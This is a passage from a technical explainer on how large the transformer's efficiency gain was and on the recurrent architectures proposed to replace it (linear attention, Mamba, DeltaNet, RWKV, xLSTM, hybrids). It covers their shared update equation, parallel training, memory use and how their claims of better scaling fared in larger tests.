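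Another choice, using passages of 128 tokens, probably made the gap too small, because these passages end soon after the point where Kaplan and colleagues' LSTMs fell behind. It's hard to say which error is larger.

The 2017 translation results offer a rough check at a scale where people did build both designs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compared the training compute that Vaswani and colleagues had listed for transformers with that of the best earlier systems, and estimated that the transformer's gain was 20- to 50-fold. But the earlier systems were ensembles, whose extra compute inflates the estimate.

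Comparing single systems gives a much smaller gain. In English–German translation, the base transformer beat the best single recurrent system with about a sixth of the compute, and in English–French the big transformer did so with about a fifth. These are lower bounds on the gain, because the transformers also scored higher, but they are far below the 77-fold gain that the LSTM curves imply for 2017. This is probably because the recurrent translation systems already used attention, while Gundlach and colleagues' LSTMs didn't. Their figures therefore compare the transformer with a weaker model than developers already had in 2017.

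The broader claim that measured progress depends on scale has decent support. Erdil and Besiroglu found a similar pattern for image recognition in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). The compute needed to classify 60% of test images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months, so an estimate of progress could differ tenfold depending on the target chosen. Epoch AI, the research institute where most of Ho's co-authors work, has also shifted its view. It accepts in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a handful of scale-dependent changes, and that earlier work mostly left out this effect.

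*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further and treats it as conclusively shown that a single efficiency multiplier is the wrong model. Experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters can't support so strong a claim, though its direction is probably right. The claim is also hard to test with other data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimated progress from benchmark scores, had too few models spanning a wide range of compute to examine whether that progress depends on scale.

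### Progress since the transformer

If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, an estimate of recent progress can include gains from a change made years ago. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. The series becomes about 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold.

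Steve Byrnes, who writes that he is far from an expert on training language models, used this argument in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) to explain away most of the eight-month halving time. One commenter objected that Ho and colleagues had data on many transformers of different sizes and dates, so the fit should in principle have shown no progress if later transformers were no better at equal compute. The objection is fair, but the commenter also noted that compute and date are so closely correlated in those data that the results are very noisy.

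Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, changes to the core learning method since 2018 have brought perhaps a tenfold gain. He attributes a factor of 2 or 3 to mixture-of-experts, a combined factor of less than 1.5 to the small refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and a factor of about 2 to refinements they left out. He separately counts methods that make long texts practical, better use of hardware, better data, and training methods such as reinforcement learning, which he considers important but hard to express as efficiency.

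To check his account, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small training project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches the performance of OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from better use of the hardware and 8 from better data. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

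Another commenter thought Byrnes was underrating recent work, and listed more than a dozen techniques in the DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested. The commenter credited one of them, an optimiser called Muon, with a twofold gain by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that they had set out to explain progress only up to 2023. Progress since then is therefore poorly measured. But the gains from earlier refinements multiplied so poorly when combined that adding up the claimed gains from a dozen new ones wouldn't be a good way to measure their overall effect.

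Sanderson and colleagues tested some refinements at two sizes, about 50 and 110 million parameters. Layer normalisation, the position encoding and a faster implementation of attention together gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one. Sparse attention, in which each token looks at only some earlier tokens, was clearly harmful in the smaller model and about neutral in the larger one. That result is shaky, because in the larger model sparse attention reached a lower final loss than the baseline but still received a gain below 1. The drop in the combined gain is more useful, since it means that some improvements fade as models grow. The tests did not include an LSTM.

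Better data may have contributed more than any of these refinements. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han compared improvements in public model recipes, from GPT-2 to Ai2's OLMo-2, with improvements in public datasets, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. UltraFineWeb is much larger, and its makers trained a classifier to pick out useful text. They found that most of the improvement came from the data, but they warn against naively concluding that the work on models was much less important.

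This doesn't conflict with the large gain from the transformer, because the comparison starts in 2019, when the leading models were already transformers. The excerpt in OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* also describes the tests as relatively small, and small tests would understate any scale-dependent improvement in the recipes. Within those limits, the result fits Gundlach and colleagues' measurements quite well. If four refinements of the transformer are together worth a factor of 1.33 and better web datasets are worth a factor of about 3, data should contribute more.

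### How large a gain would a successor need?

A successor as important as the transformer should match a well-tuned current transformer with at most about a fifth of the compute, even in small experiments. The transformer had roughly this advantage in 2017 over recurrent systems with attention, the strongest designs it had to replace. The 352-fold figure would be an unfair standard because it compares the transformer with a design that developers had abandoned years before. The successor's gain should also grow with compute. The transformer's gain over the plain LSTM roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in compute.

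A constant twofold gain would be useful, but it wouldn't amount to leapfrogging the transformer. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that training budgets have doubled about every six months. At that rate, a twofold gain equals half a year of spending growth, and a tenfold gain equals about 20 months. Ai2 claims a roughly twofold saving for Olmo Hybrid, and mixture-of-experts provided a gain of about the same size without replacing the transformer.

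A successor could also match the transformer at small scale and overtake it through a better scaling exponent. Suppose the two tie at 10^18 operations, which a university can afford, and the successor has a tenfold compute advantage at a budget 100 million times larger. If the transformer's exponent is 0.093, the successor's would have to be about 0.105. At 10^16 operations, the successor would look worse than the transformer, needing about 1.8 times as much compute.

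A difference of 0.012 is smaller than the spread among published scaling exponents for transformers alone. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that found values from 0.092 to 0.106, and the Chinchilla researchers, using different data and a different tokeniser, found 0.154. Comparing a new design's exponent with one from another paper therefore can't show that the new design scales better.

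## How do the rivals of the transformer work?

Most of the architectures proposed to replace the transformer keep a fixed-size matrix instead of a growing KV cache. They come from different fields, including control theory and research on LSTMs, and their papers use different names for the same things. But one equation describes nearly all of them, and they differ mainly in which parts of it they use.

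### One equation for most of them

As in attention, a layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v for each token. It also computes a few numbers that control its memory. At token t, it updates the memory and produces an output o as follows:

S(t) = S(t−1) × D(t) × (I − e(t) × k(t)k(t)ᵀ) + w(t) × v(t)k(t)ᵀ

o(t) = S(t) × q(t)

- S(t) is the state, a matrix with a row for each number in the value and a column for each number in the key.
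- D(t) holds the decay factors, usually between 0 and 1, one for each column of the state.
- e(t) is the erase strength, which sets how much of the content under the current key the layer removes.
- w(t) is the write strength, which sets how strongly the layer stores the new value.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged.
- The mark ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so v(t)k(t)ᵀ is a matrix containing every number in the value times every number in the key.

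The layer scales down the old state, removes part of what it has stored under the current key, and writes the new value under that key. If the layer writes v into an empty state under a key of length 1, a query equal to the key returns exactly v, and a query at right angles to it returns zero. The state therefore works like a lookup table, except that similar keys partly share their entries.

A matrix holds far more than the LSTM's row of cells. If keys and values each have 128 numbers, the matrix has 16,384, and a layer usually runs several such memories, called heads, in parallel.

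### Linear attention and RetNet

Full attention weights each earlier value v(i) by the exponential of k(i)·q(t), the dot product of its key with the current query. The exponential can't be split into a part for the key and a part for the query, so the layer needs all the old keys again for each new query. In 2020 Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues replaced the exponential with a plain dot product, after passing keys and queries through a simple function that later versions often omit. The sum over earlier tokens can then be rearranged:

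Σ v(i) × (k(i)ᵀq(t)) = (Σ v(i)k(i)ᵀ) × q(t)

The sum in brackets on the right doesn't involve the query, so the layer can keep it as a running total, called the state, and add one term per token. In the general equation, linear attention has no decay (D = I), an erase strength of 0 and a write strength of 1.

The change makes retrieval less sharp. If two keys score 5 and 3 against a query, softmax gives the first about 7.4 times the weight of the second, while linear attention gives it only 1.7 times. Linear attention also never removes anything from the state, so old entries increasingly interfere with new ones. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) identifies this interference as the central weakness that later variants try to fix.

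RetNet, which researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University published in 2023, adds a fixed decay. Each head multiplies its state by a constant slightly below 1 at every token. With a constant of 31/32, stored content loses half its strength every 22 tokens, so the head mostly reflects recent text. With 4095/4096, this takes about 2,800 tokens. Lightning Attention, which the Chinese company MiniMax used in its MiniMax-Text-01 model, also has a fixed decay. Because the decay rate doesn't depend on the text, important content, such as a name, fades from a head's state at the same rate as a comma.

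### State-space models, from S4 to Mamba-3

State-space models come from control theory, where engineers use them to describe systems that change continuously. An input signal x drives a hidden state h, which produces an output y:

dh/dt = A × h + B × x

y = C × h

Text comes in separate tokens, so the model needs a version that moves forward in steps. With a step size Δ, Mamba and Mamba-2 use

h(t) = exp(ΔA) × h(t−1) + Δ × B × x(t)

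A layer runs this on many input signals at once, and their stacked hidden states form the matrix S. B then corresponds to the key, C to the query and x to the value.

In S4, which Albert Gu and colleagues introduced in 2021, A, B, C and Δ are fixed after training, so a token's effect on the output ten tokens later is the same wherever the token appears. This makes the computation a convolution, a sliding weighted sum that a standard method can quickly calculate for all tokens at once. But the layer can't store a name while skipping the filler words around it. PyTorch's *Hybrid Models as First-Class Citizens in vLLM* (2025), a blog post about software for running language models, notes that S4 performed poorly on tasks that required copying selected tokens.

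Hyena (2023) is the main exception to the general equation. Like other long-convolution models, it kept the convolution and dropped the fixed-size state. It learns filters as long as the text and multiplies their outputs by gates computed from the tokens. The drawback is that generating each new token requires going back over the earlier inputs, unless developers convert the learned filters into a recurrence.

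Mamba, which Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023, computes Δ, B and C from the current token. For each token, Δ controls both how much of the old state the layer keeps and how much weight it gives the new token. If A is −1, a Δ of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and gives the new token a weight of 0.01, while a Δ of 2 keeps 14% and gives the new token a weight of 2. The layer can therefore leave its state almost unchanged at a comma and largely replace it at the start of a new topic, much as an LSTM can with its gates.

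*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the matrix A became simpler from S4 to Mamba-2. S4 used a structured matrix of complex numbers, and Mamba used a diagonal matrix of real numbers. Mamba-2 (Dao and Gu, 2024) uses a single number per head, so the head's whole state fades at one rate, α(t). Dao and Gu accepted this less flexible update in exchange for simpler and faster training.

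The simplification also exposed a close link with attention. Written out over all earlier tokens, with the write strength absorbed into the key, Mamba-2's output is

o(t) = Σ [α(i+1) × … × α(t)] × (k(i)·q(t)) × v(i)

This is linear attention with a decay. If α is always 0.5, the last three tokens have decay weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, from oldest to newest. Software can compute the same output either by updating a state token by token or by building a table of all pairs of tokens, as attention does. Dao and Gu called this equivalence state space duality, and it means that "state-space model" and "linear attention" refer to the same layer in this case.

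Mamba-3 (2026) makes three changes, which Lahoti and colleagues derive from the state-space view. The first is a more accurate conversion from continuous time to steps. Each update now includes the previous token's input as well as the current one:

h(t) = α(t) × h(t−1) + (1 − λ(t)) × Δ(t) × α(t) × B(t−1)x(t−1) + λ(t) × Δ(t) × B(t)x(t)

The layer computes λ, a number between 0 and 1, from the token. Setting it to 1 gives Mamba-2.

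The second change lets the state rotate as well as shrink. To track whether the input has contained an odd or even number of ones, a layer could flip the sign of a stored number each time a one appears. Multiplying by a positive decay factor can't flip the sign, but rotating by 180 degrees can. Lahoti and colleagues implement the rotations efficiently by applying them to the keys and queries. Many transformers encode word positions in much the same way, but here the angles depend on the text.

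The third change is meant to use the hardware more fully. When a Mamba model generates text, the processor does only about 2.5 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory, while an Nvidia H100 can do about 295 in large matrix multiplications. Most of the chip's computing capacity therefore goes unused. One variant of Mamba-3 writes several key–value pairs per token instead of one, which adds computation without enlarging the state. Lahoti and colleagues report that it does up to four times as many operations per generated token at a similar speed, though their training code runs about half as fast with four pairs.

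### Overwriting with the delta rule

Decay weakens everything in the state, including entries the model still needs. The delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff described in 1960, allows a layer to correct one entry. Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber applied it to linear attention in 2021, in a design now known as DeltaNet. The layer first reads what the state returns for the current key, compares this with the new value, and writes only the difference:

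S(t) = S(t−1) + β(t) × (v(t) − S(t−1)k(t)) × k(t)ᵀ

In the general equation, this means there is no decay, and the erase and write strengths both equal β(t), a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the token.

Suppose a text says that Anna is in room 12, that Ben is in room 7, and then that Anna has moved to room 30. Suppose also that each statement is one token, its value is the room number, and the keys are (1, 0) for Anna and (0, 1) for Ben. The state is then a row of two numbers. With β = 1, it changes as follows.

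| Token | Value already stored | Difference | State under the delta rule | State under linear attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, 12 | 0 | 12 | (12, 0) | (12, 0) |
| Ben, 7 | 0 | 7 | (12, 7) | (12, 7) |
| Anna, 30 | 12 | 18 | (30, 7) | (42, 7) |

A query for Anna now returns 30 under the delta rule, while linear attention returns 42, a room number no one ever had. If β were 0.5 at the last step, the delta rule would move halfway to the new value and return 21.

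The correction leaves Ben's answer unchanged only because the two keys are at right angles. If Ben's key were (0.6, 0.8), moving Anna to room 30 would change his answer from 7 to about 18. A state can hold only as many keys at right angles to each other as it has columns, so some interference is unavoidable in a long text.

The delta rule is also slow to clear the state, since each token corrects only one entry. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) therefore combines it with Mamba-2's decay. The resulting model, Gated DeltaNet, multiplies the whole state by α(t) before making the correction. It can empty the state when the subject changes by setting α near 0, and it is equivalent to DeltaNet when α is 1. In the example, an α of 0.5 at the next token would turn (30, 7) into (15, 3.5) before the new correction.

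Kimi Delta Attention gives each column of the state its own decay factor. With factors of 1 and 0, the layer could keep Anna's room and erase Ben's, turning (30, 7) into (30, 0). *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced this design at Moonshot AI, which later used it in Kimi K3.

In Kimi Delta Attention, β still controls both erasing and writing for all columns at once. Gated DeltaNet-2 replaces it with two sets of gates, one for erasing and one for writing. *FG²-GDN* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives β a separate value for each column, and a second version lets the strengths of erasing and writing differ.

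### RWKV and xLSTM

RWKV is an open-source project led by Bo Peng. Version 4 (2023) kept two running sums for each channel, or position in the layer's list of numbers: a weighted sum of past values and a sum of their weights. The layer divided the first by the second. Both sums faded at a rate fixed in training. The state was therefore a pair of lists, closer in size to an LSTM's than to linear attention's.

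Version 5 (2024) replaced these lists with a matrix-shaped state. Version 6, published alongside it, computed the decay factors from the current token. Version 7 (2025) added a form of the delta rule that, unlike DeltaNet's, can erase under one key and write under another.

The xLSTM, from Hochreiter's group, has two kinds of layer. One has a matrix memory with the update

S(t) = f(t) × S(t−1) + i(t) × v(t)k(t)ᵀ

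where f and i are the forget and input gates of the old LSTM. Apart from how it computes the gates, this is the same update as Mamba-2's. The layer also keeps a running sum of the keys, with the same gates, and uses it to scale the output.

The xLSTM can also replace an entry through its input gate, which is an exponential and so can be far larger than 1. Suppose Anna's first room has a gate of exp(0), or 1, and her second a gate of exp(5), or about 148. After scaling, a query for Anna returns (1 × 12 + 148 × 30) / 149, or about 29.9. The old room number is still in the state, but the new one outweighs it.

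The other kind of xLSTM layer also has exponential gates but keeps the LSTM's single-number cells. Its gates still depend on the layer's previous output, so it doesn't fit the general equation and has to process tokens one at a time, even in training.

The table lists the settings that turn the general equation into each design. It leaves out output scaling and the bonus that RWKV gives to the current token.

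| Design | Decay D | Erase strength e | Write strength w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | none | 0 | 1 |
| RetNet | one fixed number per head | 0 | 1 |
| Mamba-2 | one number per head, from the token | 0 | step size Δ |
| xLSTM, matrix memory | forget gate, from the token | 0 | exponential input gate |
| RWKV-5 | one fixed number per column | 0 | 1 |
| RWKV-6 | one number per column, from the token | 0 | 1 |
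| DeltaNet | none | β | β |
| Gated DeltaNet | one number per head, from the token | β | β |
| Kimi Delta Attention | one number per column, from the token | β | β |
| RWKV-7 | one number per column, from the token | one number per column, with its own key | 1 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | one number per column, from the token | one number per column | one number per row |

S4 and the first Mamba fit this pattern less neatly, because S4's fixed matrix can mix columns as well as shrink their values, and Mamba gives every number in the state its own decay factor.

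### Training in parallel

The gates, keys and values of the designs in the table depend only on the layer's input, which is available for all tokens at once during training, whereas an LSTM's gates depend on its output at the previous token. Only the state still passes from token to token, and each token updates it linearly, by multiplying it and then adding to it.

Linear rules can be combined before the state they apply to is known. Suppose one token halves a number and adds 4, and the next halves the result and adds 2. Together they take a quarter of the original number and add 4. One part of a chip can compute this combined rule without the original number, while other parts combine the rules for other pairs of tokens. The chip then combines the pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and so on. For 1,024 tokens, this method, called a parallel scan, takes ten rounds to reach the final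 state and about ten more to fill in the states between, instead of 1,024 steps in a row.

Mamba trains this way, but Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a drawback in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*. A scan produces the full state at every token. With a state of 128 by 128 numbers, 1,024 tokens require about 16.8 million numbers per head, 64 times as many as the keys and values they come from. Moving them to and from memory can take longer than the arithmetic. Mamba avoided this problem with a small state that fits in the processor's fastest memory. But it made little use of matrix multiplication, for which graphics processors have special circuits, so it left much of the hardware's speed unused.

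Chunkwise computation solves both problems. The software splits the text into chunks of, typically, 64 or 128 tokens. Within a chunk it compares all pairs of tokens, as attention does but without the softmax. Between chunks it passes on only the state. For linear attention, each token's output is the sum of two parts:

o(t) = S(start of chunk) × q(t) + Σ (k(i)·q(t)) × v(i)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the chunk up to t. Both parts are matrix multiplications when computed for a whole chunk, and the software never has to write out the states inside it.

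Processing n tokens in chunks of length c, with keys of length d, takes work that grows as n × c × d + n × d², compared with n² × d + n × d² for comparing all pairs of tokens in the text. With 8,192 tokens, chunks of 64 and keys of length 128, that is about 43 times less work, ignoring constant factors. The number of sequential steps falls from 8,192, one per token, to 128, one per chunk. Developers can choose the chunk length that best suits their hardware, from a single token, which gives the ordinary recurrence, to the whole text, which gives the attention-like form.

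The delta rule was harder to handle because each correction depends on what the state already contains. The original DeltaNet code therefore went through the text token by token, and the design attracted little use for three years. Yang, Wang and colleagues found a way round this. A DeltaNet state is the same as a linear-attention state that stores the corrections instead of the values. In the example with the rooms, the corrections are 12, 7 and 18, and the two for Anna add up to 30. Within a chunk, the corrections satisfy

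u(t) = β(t) × (v(t) − S(start of chunk)k(t) − Σ (k(i)·k(t)) × u(i))

where the sum runs over the earlier tokens of the chunk. This is a small set of linear equations, and the software can solve it for a whole chunk with matrix operations and then proceed as for linear attention. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention use extended versions of the same method.

With scans and chunks, these designs no longer have the LSTM's main handicap in training.

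### The state and the cache compared

Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 has both attention and Mamba-2 layers, so their memory use can be compared within one model. According to PyTorch, the KV cache of an attention layer takes about 64 KiB for every 16 tokens, or 4 KiB per token. (A KiB is 1,024 bytes and a MiB is 1,024 KiB.) This is enough for eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each, the same as one layer of the 80-layer example in the first section. The state of a Mamba-2 layer takes 2.57 MiB, however long the sequence is.

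| Length of text | KV cache, one attention layer | State, one Mamba-2 layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 3.9 MiB | 2.57 MiB | 1.5 |
| 100,000 tokens | 391 MiB | 2.57 MiB | 152 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 3,906 MiB | 2.57 MiB | 1,520 |

The recurrent layer and the attention layer use the same amount of memory at about 660 tokens. For a short question and answer, the recurrent layer uses more, so its saving matters mainly for long documents, long chains of reasoning and AI agents that accumulate a long history. The saving would be smaller against transformers with smaller caches.

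In practice, the recurrent layer's memory grows somewhat because services save copies of its state. They often reuse earlier work when a new request begins with the same text as an old one. With a KV cache, they can keep the part that matches and discard the rest. A state mixes everything up to one point in the text, so a service can resume only from points where it saved a copy. Saving a copy at every token would take over 600 times as much memory as the KV cache in the Nemotron example. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, report that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, saves Kimi K3's state about every 32,000 tokens and at the ends of prompts. At that interval, a million tokens would add about 30 copies of the Nemotron state, or 77 MiB, which is 2% of the size of the KV cache.

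### Why the equations became so similar

The newest designs differ by a gate or two. Cerruti and colleagues show that Gated DeltaNet-2 becomes Kimi Delta Attention if its erase and write gates all share one value, which in turn becomes Gated DeltaNet if all its decay factors are equal. RWKV and xLSTM had different starting points but reached closely related update rules.

A fixed-size memory fills up, so a layer needs a way to discard old content and a way to replace a single entry. Decay is a simple way to do the first, and the delta rule is a simple way to do the second. Both also follow from treating the state as a small model that learns, as it reads the input, to return value v when given key k. Linear attention then corresponds to a learning step that moves the state's output further towards v, even when the output is already correct. The delta rule corresponds to a step that reduces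 the squared error, so it makes no change once the output is correct. In this framework, which Yang and colleagues apply to Gated DeltaNet, decay loosens the requirement that the new state stay close to the old one.

Hardware probably restricts the choice even more. An update has to be linear in the state to be computed with a scan or in chunks, and it has to reduce to matrix multiplications to run fast. This rules out most of the updates a researcher might otherwise try. For example, the obvious way to give β a separate value for each column would have broken the fast chunkwise method for Kimi Delta Attention, so Sun and colleagues chose a symmetrical version that preserved it. RWKV-7 has a less restricted erase step and needs a more general method. The equations may therefore have converged partly because current graphics processors compute these forms well.

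The convergence would be stronger evidence of a good design if the groups had worked independently. Songlin Yang co-wrote the paper that made DeltaNet trainable in parallel, the Gated DeltaNet paper and the Kimi Linear paper, and much of the work uses the same open-source code library. xLSTM and Mamba-2 are a better example of independent convergence. Both appeared in May 2024 with nearly the same matrix update, although both groups could build on earlier work on linear attention.

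Lahoti and colleagues argue that Mamba-3's changes follow naturally from the state-space view but aren't obvious from the others. DeltaNet can still gain an ability similar to Mamba-3's rotations if β is allowed to rise towards 2, because the correction then overshoots and can flip the sign of a stored value.

Similar equations also make improvements easy to copy. A developer that already trains Gated DeltaNet can adopt Kimi Delta Attention by changing how it computes the decay, and Moonshot published the code for doing this efficiently. The Russian company Yandex has since used Kimi Delta Attention in its model *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which it trained from scratch.

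## Did the rivals' claims of better scaling survive larger tests?

The claims of better scaling mostly did not survive larger tests for pure recurrent models, though they held up better for hybrids. Several pure recurrent models predict ordinary text about as well as transformers of the same size. But no one has convincingly shown that their advantage grows with scale, and in the largest controlled test they were much worse at copying from earlier text.

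The table lists the largest models behind the original claims. Pythia, OPT, BLOOM and Llama 2 are families of openly released transformers.

| Design | Developers | Largest model | Training tokens | Transformers in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-4 (2023) | open-source project | 14 billion parameters | 330 billion | Pythia, OPT, BLOOM |
| RetNet (2023) | Microsoft, Tsinghua University | 6.7 billion | 100 billion | their own |
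| Mamba (2023) | Gu and Dao | 2.8 billion | 300 billion | Pythia, OPT and others; their own up to 1.3 billion |
| Griffin (2024) | Google DeepMind | 14 billion | 300 billion | Llama 2; their own |
| xLSTM (2024) | Hochreiter's group in Linz | 1.3 billion | 300 billion | their own, in the style of Llama |

### Mamba

Gu and Dao's *Mamba* (2023) became known for the claim that Mamba matches transformers twice its size. The evidence was a comparison with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text with the same tokenizer and number of tokens. The 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba averaged 63.3% on six tests of sentence completion and simple reasoning. Pythia averaged 59.1% at the same size and 61.7% at 6.9 billion parameters.

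Gu and Dao also trained their own transformers, ranging from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. One kind followed GPT-3's design. The other, called Transformer++, added refinements from newer models such as Llama, along with a higher learning rate. Mamba matched Transformer++ but didn't clearly beat it.

Together, the two results weaken the claim that Mamba has a twofold advantage over Pythia. If Mamba only ties with an up-to-date transformer, much of that advantage probably came from newer training methods that a transformer can use too. This inference is rough because the comparisons used different amounts of training. A tie was still an achievement, since no earlier model without attention had managed one. Gu and Dao also warned that their models were small and that Mamba might not compare as well at 7 billion parameters and above.

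Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues tested these claims at Nvidia in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024). They trained a Mamba, a Mamba-2 and a transformer, each with a little over 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. They then trained a Mamba-2, a transformer and a hybrid on 3.5 trillion tokens. Gu and Dao, who created Mamba, were among the co-authors, so the study was unlikely to be biased against it.

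| Test | Training tokens | Transformer | Mamba | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five common tests, average | 1.1 trillion | 67.9 | 68.1 | 68.6 | – |
| Five common tests, average | 3.5 trillion | 68.1 | – | 70.6 | 70.7 |
| MMLU, with five worked examples | 1.1 trillion | 46.3 | 28.0 | 29.2 | – |
| MMLU, with five worked examples | 3.5 trillion | 50.1 | – | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| RULER, texts of about 4,000 tokens | 3.5 trillion | 77.6 | – | 52.1 | 82.0 |

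The pure models matched or beat the transformer on common tests. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, even after training on 1.1 trillion tokens.

The pure models did about as well as the transformer when they didn't have to choose a letter. Waleffe and colleagues repeated the exam without showing the lettered options, and measured the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer. Mamba scored 39.3%, the transformer 39.2% and Mamba-2 38.2%. The pure models had trouble connecting an answer to its letter, and longer training mostly fixed this. Worked examples still helped the transformer more. After 3.5 trillion tokens of training, five examples raised its score by 4.4 points and Mamba-2's by 1.5.

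Copying did not improve in the same way. In the phonebook test, the model reads a list of names and numbers and then must give one person's number. The transformer was almost perfect up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training passages. Both pure models began making mistakes at about 500 tokens, and even after the longer training, Mamba-2 failed beyond about 1,000. The wrong numbers often shared several digits with the right one. Giving the name before the list helped, but the models still made mistakes on lists shorter than their training passages.

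Mamba-2 showed the same weakness on RULER, a set of retrieval and tracking tasks. It almost always found a single fact in irrelevant text, but its score fell to between 5.5% and 40% when Waleffe and colleagues surrounded the target with many similar entries.

Mamba-2's lead on common tests is less certain than the transformer's lead on copying. Tripling the training data raised the transformer's average on the five tests by only 0.3 points, and Mamba-2's by 2.1. All the models used the same learning rates, which were three times higher in the longer runs. These rates may have suited the transformer less well, so tuning each model separately might have shrunk Mamba-2's lead.

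The hybrid had 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. It beat the transformer on all twelve standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. It did the phonebook task perfectly on texts of up to about 5,500 tokens, longer than any passage it was trained on. Waleffe and colleagues predicted that the hybrid would generate tokens up to eight times faster than the transformer on long texts.

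The hybrid's results were more mixed when Waleffe and colleagues extended both models' context to 32,000 tokens. It led on RULER by 69.9 to 56.5, but trailed on nine more natural long-document tasks by 44.2 to 45.6. Its worst results were on questions that required combining information from several documents. The hybrid also trailed the transformer on MMLU until both had trained on about 1.5 trillion tokens, so a shorter experiment would have shown the transformer ahead on that test.

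The most heavily trained pure Mamba model was Falcon Mamba, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2024. It had about 7.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 5.8 trillion tokens. The institute reported that the model beat leading transformers of similar size, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on public benchmarks. But the institute didn't train a transformer on the same data, so better data could explain the result.

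The RWKV project's evaluation page includes a less favourable comparison. Its main test, Uncheatable Eval, measures how well models compress recent papers, news, fiction and code that they are unlikely to have seen in training. Falcon Mamba scored 7.55, worse than Mistral 7B at 7.41 and Llama 3 8B at 7.16 (lower is better). The project competes with Falcon Mamba but has no obvious reason to favour transformers. The institute's next generation, Falcon-H1, was a hybrid, and the Falcon-H1 model of about the same size scored 7.34.

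### RWKV

In *RWKV*, Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023) trained six models and claimed that they performed on par with transformers of similar size. The researchers called the largest, with 14 billion parameters, by far the largest dense recurrent network anyone had trained. A dense network uses all its parameters for every token.

Gu and Dao's results support the claim at about 7 billion parameters. In their table, RWKV averaged 62.5%, between Pythia at 61.7% and OPT at 62.9%. But Mamba averaged 63.3% with well under half as many parameters, so matching Pythia and OPT was not a very demanding standard.

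Peng and colleagues left out models such as Llama, which had trained on much more text, to compare models with similar training compute. This was a fair test of efficiency, but it also excluded the transformers with the best training methods, so the result couldn't show that RWKV was competitive with the best transformers of 2023.

They also trained 45 smaller RWKV models, varying the model size and the amount of data. The best results at each compute budget fell almost exactly on a straight line on logarithmic scales, as a transformer's do. This resolved a doubt raised by the LSTM, which had not followed that pattern. The results showed that RWKV improved predictably with compute, but not that it improved faster than a transformer.

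The later evidence for RWKV-7 is stronger in some ways. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, released four models with 0.19 to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.6 to 5.6 trillion tokens. They claimed the best multilingual results among models of about 3 billion parameters, and nearly the best English results despite less training than the leading models. The RWKV-7 models started from older RWKV checkpoints and used the project's own data, so the results still don't isolate the effect of the architecture.

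### RetNet and Griffin

RetNet's developers trained RetNets and transformers with 1.3, 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters and compared their perplexity, the exponential of the loss. They reported that RetNet tended to have lower perplexity than the transformer above about 2 billion parameters. If that trend continued, RetNet's advantage would grow with model size, as it would need to for RetNet to succeed the transformer.

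Three model sizes are very little evidence for a crossing point. Models of all three sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, about 77 per parameter for the smallest and 15 for the largest, so the comparison varied training data per parameter as well as model size.

Gu and Dao included RetNet in their own scaling tests, where it did worse than Transformer++. But those tests stopped at 1.3 billion parameters, below the supposed crossing point, so they can't refute the claim. The claim seems to have lapsed without anyone disproving it. No one seems to have published a test of RetNet at a much larger scale, and the Microsoft group's next major design, YOCO, combined a newer form of RetNet's layer with attention.

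In 2024, Google DeepMind introduced Hawk, which is purely recurrent, and Griffin, which combines recurrent layers with attention over a limited window of recent tokens. Soham De and colleagues trained Hawk with up to 7 billion parameters and Griffin with up to 14 billion. They reported that Griffin matched Llama 2 after training on 300 billion tokens, whereas Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion.

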